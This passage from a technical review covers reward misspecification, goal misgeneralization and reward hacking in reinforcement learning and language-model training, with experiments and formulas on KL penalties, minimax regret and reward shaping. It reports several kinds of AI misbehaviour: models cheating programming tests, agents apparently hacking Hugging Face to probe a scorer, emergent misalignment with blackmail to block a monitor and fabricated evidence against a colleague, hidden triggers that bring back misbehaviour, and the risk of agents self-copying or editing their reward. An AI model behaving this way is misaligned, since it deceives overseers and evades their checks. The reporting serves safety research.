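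Byrnes points out that even one mistake may be too many for some plans, such as an agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, because the correction comes only after the agent has carried out the plan. His clearest example of values overriding reward is a person who avoids an addictive drug. Taking the drug would be rewarding, but the person expects it to be bad, so they don't take it and never receive the reward that might change their mind.

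Continued learning is also risky, because it fits the agent's values to any errors in the reward. Byrnes considers stopping the updates at some point to prevent this, but thinks simply switching off learning is too crude. It would leave the agent with whatever mistaken values it had at the time.

### The coin at the end of the level

In their best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. They trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place the agent could reach.

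The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested an agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. This is weak evidence that it sought the coin, because a simple rule that moved right, with random jumps, got it in 55.5 percent, as the coin was often in the way. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, their agent earned almost the same reward.

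Slightly varying the coin's position in training made a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, agents went to the end without the coin much less often. Shah and colleagues found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. But in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position across quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on its location.

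They also found that the CoinRun agent's value estimates were highest next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When they made the wall passable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases, even though the estimates fell. Unlike the agents in Byrnes's account, this agent did not use its value function for planning. Its policy and its value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, so the value function would have given the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

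Sometimes the training rewards don't determine which choices are mistakes. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. That was a mistake if the designer wanted the agent to reach lines, but not if the designer wanted it to reach yellow objects, and every training reward fits both goals.

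### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that kept pursuing the wrong goal even though it could observe that it was losing reward. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. The agent earned reward only for its own visits, with a penalty for each visit out of order.

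They then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed it and was penalized repeatedly, doing far worse than an agent that moved at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and explore. But in training it had never had a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, so it had no reason to learn to use the rewards that way. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which did much less damage.

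### Is reward itself the goal?

Reward itself is also one of the goals that fit the training data. An agent whose goal is to get parcels onto the table and one whose goal is reward will both deliver parcels as long as deliveries earn reward. Turner thinks training usually produces something like the first agent. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he answers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by replying that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the only red object, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

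Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that they don't apply to realistic agents because they require the learner to take account of options it would never try. An agent that already cares about clearing trash might also avoid the reward button because pressing it would train it to care about the button instead.

Critics think this underestimates how often agents will aim at reward. *when is reward ever the optimization target* describes the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an agent that searches for the plan that scores highest under a stored reward function aims at reward by design.

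Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other agents might learn to seek reward because it is a simple goal that works across all of training. For an agent trained on mazes and sonnets, a desire for reward helps with both tasks, while a desire to solve mazes helps with only one. Turner accepts that broad training might favour reward-seeking for this reason, but notes that it also favours actually doing the tasks. Redwood Research adds that an agent might instead have a related goal, such as being deployed, and might then not care about reward itself.

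Evidence from language models since Turner's essay gives the critics some support. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded or graded as some training runs progressed, both in games and in tests of ability and alignment. OpenAI warns elsewhere that such reasoning is a poor measure of reward-seeking, because a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them.

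The contrastive test by Højmark and colleagues avoids this problem by changing the model's beliefs and observing what it does. Besides o3, they tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percent in the original model and 86 percent in a version trained to exploit faulty rewards. This shows that training can make a model much more responsive to its beliefs about a grader, but it doesn't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake.

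### Announcing a new reward to a frozen agent

The dispute matters to a principal that wants to steer a frozen agent by telling it about a new reward. Suppose a warehouse robot can read notices, and the owner tells it that trips to the west end now earn double the reward. If Turner is right and the robot cares about packed parcels, it will change its route only if it infers from the notice that it can pack more parcels in the west. A robot that simply heads east will ignore the notice. In either case, the owner would have to resume training for the larger reward itself to change the robot's behavior.

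A robot that seeks reward will go west as soon as it believes the notice. This makes it easier to steer, but anyone who can forge a notice can steer it too. It will also follow a notice that contains a mistake, even if it knows what the owner wants. The agents that respond best to announced rewards may therefore be the most likely to exploit a faulty reward.

A change of route would not prove that the robot seeks reward, because it might have learned to treat notices as instructions. To distinguish these two explanations, the owner would have to announce a reward for something that the instructions forbid. Højmark and colleagues tested models in this kind of conflict, but they changed the models' beliefs by training them further on documents. Their results therefore do not show how much a message alone would change a frozen model's behavior.

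Even accurate information about rewards may not be enough to change a frozen agent's behaviour, as the agent that followed the bad guide shows.

### Adding the missing cases

The most direct remedy is to include situations in training where the intended goal and its substitutes require different actions. The CoinRun results suggest that a few such situations can be enough, but the designer has to know which ones to include. Shah and colleagues point out that many conditions stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. For example, an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the COVID-19 pandemic might keep booking them when its user would now prefer video calls.

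Armstrong and colleagues collected the missing cases after the environment had changed. Their system recorded the start of 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any rewards, and compared these recordings with its training data. It produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels. An agent that pursued the average of both goals, without any human choice, got it in 65.4 percent.

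Unlike the standard agent, these agents also practised in the changed levels, so some of the improvement may come from that practice. The method is proprietary, and its inventors tested it on only one game.

### Minimax regret training

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to search for the missing cases automatically. Regret is the difference between the return an agent gets in a situation and the best return possible there:

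G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is a level (one layout of the environment), and V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π in that level. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent is trained to minimise that regret.

Suppose the table is in the west in 1 percent of training layouts and in the east in the rest. A robot that always finds it earns 1, and a robot that always goes east earns 0.99 on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it can stop within 0.02 of the best average, it may produce the robot that always goes east. That robot would earn 0.1 in a new warehouse where the table is in the west 90 percent of the time. Under minimax regret training, the adversary would choose only layouts with the table in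 the west, where this robot's regret is 1. Any robot within 0.02 of the minimax optimum would earn at least 0.98 in the new warehouse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both parts of this in general. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the share of revealing levels is no larger than the training error ε, some policy that pursues the substitute goal counts as good enough under ordinary training, though they did not prove that training will find it. With minimax regret, every policy within ε of the optimum is also within ε of the best possible return under any mix of the levels available to the adversary.

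The guarantee requires the agent to observe which level it is in, although a weaker version allows for hidden information. The adversary must also be able to create the revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. Choosing levels for high regret works better here than choosing them for low return. Every policy earns nothing in an impossible level, so an adversary that looks for low returns may keep choosing it, while one that looks for high regret has no reason to, because regret there is zero.

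The experiments used three grid worlds. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and the training levels usually had more chests than keys. The adversary could not calculate the ideal policy, so practical versions stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them. One version, ACCEL, also made random edits to the stored levels.

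Ordinary training on random levels needed about 10 percent revealing levels in the corner and key games and about 1 percent in the dish game, so the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1 percent in the corner game. ACCEL performed well in every game with as few as one revealing level in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact best return for each level.

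Designers usually don't know the best possible return in a level, so regret was estimated using the highest return the agent had achieved there. This estimate can hide the levels that matter most. If three chests are available but the agent has never opened more than one, opening one again gives an estimated regret of zero, although the true regret is two chests. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The adversary also fails if levels that expose the wrong goal never arise, unless its edits can create them.

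### Cases that nobody can score

For some goals, the designer can create a revealing case but still can't reward the right answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that answers questions about the weather from a report. The report covers temperature and rainfall but not sunshine, so the developers can check only the system's answers about the first two.

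One system might always give its honest best guess, while another gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. If the developers' marks are right throughout training, both earn full reward. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce the other kind.

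An adversary might find a question on which the two systems disagreed, but this would not help if the developers could not tell which answer was honest. They would need evidence about how the system arrived at its answers. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the network's internal calculations, but they warn that training against such a check might produce a system that passes it and still deceives the developers.

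## Rewards and penalties in the training of language models

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with rewards. The reward for each answer is a score from a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer, or from an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass. Both kinds of score are proxies, and a model can learn to exploit either. Developers commonly add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

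### The reward and the charge for moving

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula fits the recorded choices:

P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points to 95 percent.

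The policy, which is the language model in training, then writes answers, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The penalty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀. For each answer the new policy might give, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer is now than it was at the start. KL is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the new policy gives each answer:

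KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

Suppose the starting model gives answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. If training changes these shares to 77 and 23 percent, KL is 0.07. If it changes them to 31 and 69 percent, KL is 1.0.

Training maximises the average reward minus β × KL. The coefficient β is a price per unit of KL, and a fixed limit on KL would be the corresponding quota. In practice, the training system often applies the penalty to each token, which is a word or part of a word. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 and β is 0.1, writing that token reduces the reward by 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14. Writing a token that has become less likely increases the reward.

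The best policy under this charge has a simple form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

If B scores 1 point more than A and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of B by e, or about 2.7. If B's share starts at 10 percent, it rises to only 23 percent. An answer that the starting model rarely gives needs a large reward to become common.

### When the policy leaves familiar ground

A reward model learns from a set of answers, often written by the model that the policy starts from. As the policy learns, it writes answers that were rare in that set, so the reward model has to extrapolate. This can happen even if people's preferences stay the same.

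Best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, raises the same problem without any training. The usual formula for its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The chosen answer is then roughly in the top thousandth of the starting model's answers, as ranked by the reward model, and the reward model's training data may have included few answers like it.

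Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

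The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that these curves fit the gold score:

Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when the KL is 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and falls back to zero at a KL of 25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

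Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

In these runs, a higher KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier but did not improve its gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

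Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy cannot explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in the gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Either the errors had a different distribution, or optimisation was finding answers for which the proxy was systematically wrong.

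Methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for the length of answers did not prevent the decline.

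### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A developer has M comparisons and a KL limit of K, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

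σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The first term in the braces limits the gain from moving a given distance, and the second limits the gain from the information in the comparisons. Once K exceeds the second term, the bound stops rising. The table uses p = 0.001.

| Comparisons | KL at which the bound stops rising | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 100,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
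| 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |

Ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of KL, and each such increase adds less to the gain than the one before. A KL limit that suits a large data set is too loose for a small one.

In this model, a comparison of two answers gives no information about a third, but a real reward model generalises between similar answers. Aouad and colleagues therefore tested whether the same pattern appears in practice. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labelled pairs. For each proxy, they found the best-of-n setting with the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

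For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, while one based on M itself explained 57.1 percent. A curve based on log M without the square root explained 99.0 percent, so returns clearly diminish steeply, but this test doesn't settle the exact formula. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies, with error-free labels. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

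Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. Training can lead a policy to write answers that the starting model would almost never produce, so the experiment may understate how badly a proxy can fail.

### Bounded and centred rewards

Another approach is to change how much a high score is worth. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that the reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Their method, Preference as Reward or PAR, compares the score r of the policy's answer with the score r_ref of an answer from the starting model to the same prompt:

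reward = 1/(1 + e^(−(r − r_ref)))

The reward is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. Raising the new answer's lead from 0 to 1 point increases the reward by 0.23, but raising it from 3 to 6 increases it by only 0.045. A policy that finds a trick worth 3 extra points late in training therefore gains little from it. With a single reference answer, the formula keeps any two answers in the same order but changes how much the policy gains by moving towards the better-scoring one. The size of that gain matters because the move also incurs a KL penalty.

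Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 prompts using PPO, a common policy-gradient method. They compared PAR with seven other defences. The table shows some results after one pass through the data. A larger language model judged the answers against those of the starting model, adjusting for length, and also scored them on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Reward during training | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
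|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Cut off one standard deviation from the running average | 0% | 1.26 |
| From a reward model averaged from several | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The cut-off in the third row may have failed because it moves with the average. As the policy's scores rise, so does the ceiling.

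Two of the researchers also judged 200 answers from a separate PAR experiment. One preferred the policy's answers 70 percent of the time and the other 71.5 percent, close to the automatic judge's 68.5 percent.

The upper limit on the reward does not by itself keep the policy near its starting point. The reward in the main experiment could vary by at most 1, but β was only 0.005, so the best policy could still multiply the odds of an answer by up to e²⁰⁰. Fu and colleagues instead emphasise that the limit helps PPO, because very large rewards make its learned value function unstable. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no value function and compares each answer with others to the same prompt. PAR did little to improve the best checkpoint of a training run. Its main advantage was that the policy stayed good for longer, so developers did not have to stop training at exactly the right time.

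### A reward designed around the penalty

An accurate reward may not produce the best behaviour when a KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, treat the choice of reward as a Stackelberg game, the leader–follower game described earlier. The leader chooses a reward between 0 and B for each answer, and the language model, as follower, adopts the best policy under that reward and the KL penalty.

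In their example, a model gives a politically slanted answer 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. Using those values as rewards raises the neutral share to 23 percent, which gives the user an average value of 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises the neutral share to 69 percent and the user's average value to 1.69.

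Wang and colleagues proved that the best reward gives B to every answer worth more than a threshold and 0 to every answer worth less. The threshold equals the resulting policy's average value, because making an answer more common raises the average only if that answer is better than average.

For example, suppose a model gives bad, fair and good answers 60, 35 and 5 percent of the time, and these answers are worth 0, 1 and 2. If the maximum reward triples an answer's odds, rewarding both fair and good answers gives an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.59 for rewarding only good ones. If it multiplies the odds by 20, rewarding only good answers is better, with an average of 1.21 instead of 1.05. The threshold also depends on what the starting model tends to write, so a developer who replaces that model has to recalculate it.

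In practice, Wang and colleagues estimate the threshold m from ten answers per prompt and use a smoother reward:

B/(1 + e^(−α(r − m)))

Here r is the original score and α controls how sharply the reward rises at the threshold. They applied the reward while the model was writing, by adjusting the probabilities of its next tokens. This lets a principal use a new reward without changing the model's weights.

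They tested the method with Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct on two sets of prompts. With one way of adjusting the tokens, average scores rose as follows:

| Model and prompts | No adjustment | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Using a reward at all produced most of the gain, and shaping the reward added less. On average, GPT-4 rated answers from the shaped reward as good as or better than those from the original reward 67 percent of the time. This figure counts ties in favour of shaping, so two identical methods would also score above 50 percent.

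Wang and colleagues also trained the score predictor on one set of prompts and used it on two others, including one designed to elicit harmful answers. The shaped reward still led to the highest scores. This is evidence that it can still work when the prompts change, though the scores came from a reward model.

### Charging for the exploit itself

Bounded rewards limit the gain from every high score, whether or not it was earned honestly. *IR³* (2026) proposes targeting only the dishonest part by splitting an estimated reward into a "clean" component and a "hacking" component that reflects exploitable features. A developer can then train on the clean component alone, subtract the hacking component as a penalty, or cap hacking and enforce the cap with a self-updating price like those described earlier.

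All three options fail if the policy finds a trick that the hacking component misses. Under the third option, the price may even fall, because measured hacking has gone down.

### What a model learns by cheating

Automatic checkers avoid some errors of reward models, but a language model may be able to pass the check without doing the task. Khalifa and Khan (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a test environment that records both whether a program passes its tests and whether its answer is mathematically correct. They found that a model could learn to cheat from worked examples before reinforcement learning began, even if only 1 percent of the examples contained cheating. The cheating could then reappear during reinforcement learning, which amplified it and spread it to other kinds of task.

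An agent can also investigate the system that scores it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

Cheating can affect behaviour that the reward never measured. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this effect, which Anthropic had reported the year before. In five separate runs, they trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program would fail, but the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected outputs into it. The prompt hinted at these tricks.

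The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to programming. In one test, an automated investigator tried 101 scenarios designed to reveal harmful or deceptive behaviour. In another, the model could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it. In a third, the model worked for a trading firm that would give it more influence if a human colleague broke the rules, and it could invent evidence against that colleague.

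Misbehaviour in these tests rose as the models learned to cheat. It did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, and it stayed low when the programming tasks had no loopholes. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". Jose and Stastny suggest that the model has already learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad conduct in general, so rewarding cheating also strengthens other bad conduct.

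### Inoculation prompting

Changing the prompt can change what a model learns from the same reward. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, or says that it is acceptable, and removes the instruction afterwards. Jose and Stastny told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it did about as well in the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat.

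In a simpler example of this idea, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, though they wanted only the playfulness. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model became almost as playful as it would have been without that instruction, but hardly any briefer under neutral prompts. The prompt already made the model brief, so training had little left to change. Prompts that produced the unwanted trait more strongly before training tended to be better at preventing the model from learning it. Training with some prompts even reduced the trait below its original level.

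The evidence for inoculation against the effects of cheating is mixed. When Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried it on other models, the prompt that asked for cheating produced the most misalignment on average. They said that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning, without controlling the prompts used during it. They first trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to express this view, even when challenged, and approved of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

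Documents could add a new association more easily. When Jose and Stastny used them to link cheating with judging actions by their consequences, the model made more such judgments after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that a model's stated beliefs can be a poor guide to what it will learn from later rewards. They tested only one model and one set of programming tasks.

### Behaviour that returns with a cue

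Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place but tie it to the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on insecure code while telling it that it was evil. The model rarely misbehaved without that instruction, but prompts such as "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree.

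Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that much less obvious cues can trigger the trained behavior. In one test, they used training data that makes GPT-4.1 claim to be Hitler when a question asks for a particular format. An ordinary model trained on this data made the claim 31 percent of the time. Inoculated models almost never did so without a system prompt (a general instruction placed before the conversation). With the inoculation prompt restored, they made the claim in nearly all their answers, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered it. The effect varied widely between training runs, and a differently worded inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers.

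This experiment trained the model on answers it had not written, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own. Dubiński and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of data in another experiment, which trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's. After training on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered misalignment. Training on their own answers did not help all the models tested.

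Adding good examples can hide a problem in the same way. When 90 percent of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for an answer formatted as a Python string, 25 percent of its answers were misaligned. A developer who tested the model with only the standard questions would have thought it safe.

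The developer would need to test prompts that resemble the training ones, but similarity in meaning is an unreliable guide to which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word as the cue and found that negating the prompt often still produced misaligned behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts that recovered more of the suppressed behaviour produced internal network activity closer to that of the inoculation prompt. This comparison could help developers choose prompts to test before release.

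## Designing incentives for the worst case

Testing more prompts or more environments helps only if the tests include the case that later goes wrong. Robust design instead asks the principal to decide in advance which environments or rewards might turn out to be the true ones. Researchers call this collection an uncertainty set. The principal then picks the plan whose worst result over the set is best:

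max over π of min over θ in Θ of V(π, θ)

Here Θ is the uncertainty set, and V(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π if θ is the true case. If the principal chooses an incentive instead of a policy, π is the policy the agent would adopt under that incentive.

Suppose the warehouse owner thinks there is a 10 percent chance that staff will move the pots closer to the fast aisle. The table gives the value per trip.

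| Plan | Pots stay | Pots move closer | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast aisle | 1 | −3 | 0.6 | −3 |
| Slow aisle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast aisle is better on average, but the robust plan uses the slow one. The owner gives up an average of 0.6 per trip to avoid the chance of losing 3. A robot that is penalized 20 for each broken pot and relearns quickly would do better than either plan, because it would change aisles only if the pots moved. So robust planning is most useful for a frozen agent, or one that learns too slowly to avoid the damage.

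An uncertainty set can also be a range of rewards around the one the designer wrote, or a family of probability distributions. In *Distributionally Robust Contract Design with Deferred Inspection* (2025), for example, the principal knows only certain moments of the distribution of agents' types, such as the average. Minimax regret training also plans for the worst case, but it minimizes the largest shortfall from the best possible return.

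### Treating the written reward as evidence

Knowing which situations a designer had in mind can show which parts of a reward are unreliable. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so her reward favours short routes and penalises grass. After deployment, the robot comes to lava. Alice set no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may drive into it.

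Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if the resulting behaviour in training is truly good:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(κG)

G is the average true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and κ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

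Suppose crossing the lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10 to Alice, and the robot initially considers these equally likely. Training contained no lava, so the reward she wrote leaves them equally likely. It is evidence against rewards that favour grass, because under those it would have been a poor choice for training.

The robot now has to decide whether to cross the lava, which would save 2 in travel. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises its average return crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case compares −8 for crossing with 0 for going round, and goes round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning because a robot that maximises its average return acts as if the average reward were certain.

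The experiments used small grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that agreed throughout training, but in testing one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which directly indicated lava. The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than those that took the reward literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it labelled some lava as the target.

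Worst-case planning also needs a common zero point for the candidate rewards. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 3 under one candidate, and 1 and 2 under another. The second action has the better worst case, 2 against 1. Adding 10 to both values under the second candidate doesn't change which action ranks higher under that candidate, but the first action now has the better worst case, 5 against 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by measuring rewards relative to typical behaviour in training, though they expected the right zero point to depend on the situation.

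The original method also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes this about the written reward, but not about the true one. It requires only that Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards is feasible.

### Why a KL penalty works like insurance

Many training methods already include some protection against the worst case. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that the best policy under any of a general class of penalties is also a best policy against an adversary that can alter the reward within limits. The class includes the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for randomness. Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus is a KL penalty towards a policy that chooses every action equally often.

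Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the limits. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward for action a, with a negative number for an increase. If π₀ is the starting policy and β is the price per unit of KL, the adversary can make any changes that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) e^(Δ(a)/β) ≤ 1

The worst cut to the reward for action a under policy π is β log(π(a)/π₀(a)), which equals the penalty for that action. The penalty therefore subtracts the worst error in the set from the agent's reward in advance.

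The language model from earlier starts by giving answer A 90 percent of the time and answer B 10 percent. A scores 0, B scores 1, and β is 1.

| Policy | Share of B | Average reward if the scores are right | Guaranteed average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Best under the penalty | 23% | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Always B | 100% | 1 | −1.30 |

Against the middle policy, the adversary cuts B's reward by 0.84 and raises A's by 0.16. Both answers then have a reward of 0.16, so changing how often the policy gives each one would not raise its expected reward.

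This guarantee does not hold for every error, because the adversary has to offset a cut in one action's reward with an increase in another's. If B were worth 0.84 less and A no more than before, the middle policy would earn only 0.04. Raising β extends the guarantee to larger errors but lowers it from 0.16 to 0.13 at β = 2. A penalty also gives the policy no information about which high scores are false. That fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that a higher KL penalty did not improve true quality at a given distance from the starting policy.

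### Removing duplicate rewards

A training system can also explicitly search a set of rewards for the worst one. Such a set usually contains many rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping and therefore rank all policies in the same order. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping one reward from each group of equivalent rewards.

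Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons. Both lead to the same next state, and each press earns a reward between 0 and 1. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, so only their difference affects the choice. The adversary can therefore search over one number, the difference, instead of over pairs of rewards. Liu and colleagues estimate that this cuts the search from about 16,000 trials to 20 for one narrow band of rewards.

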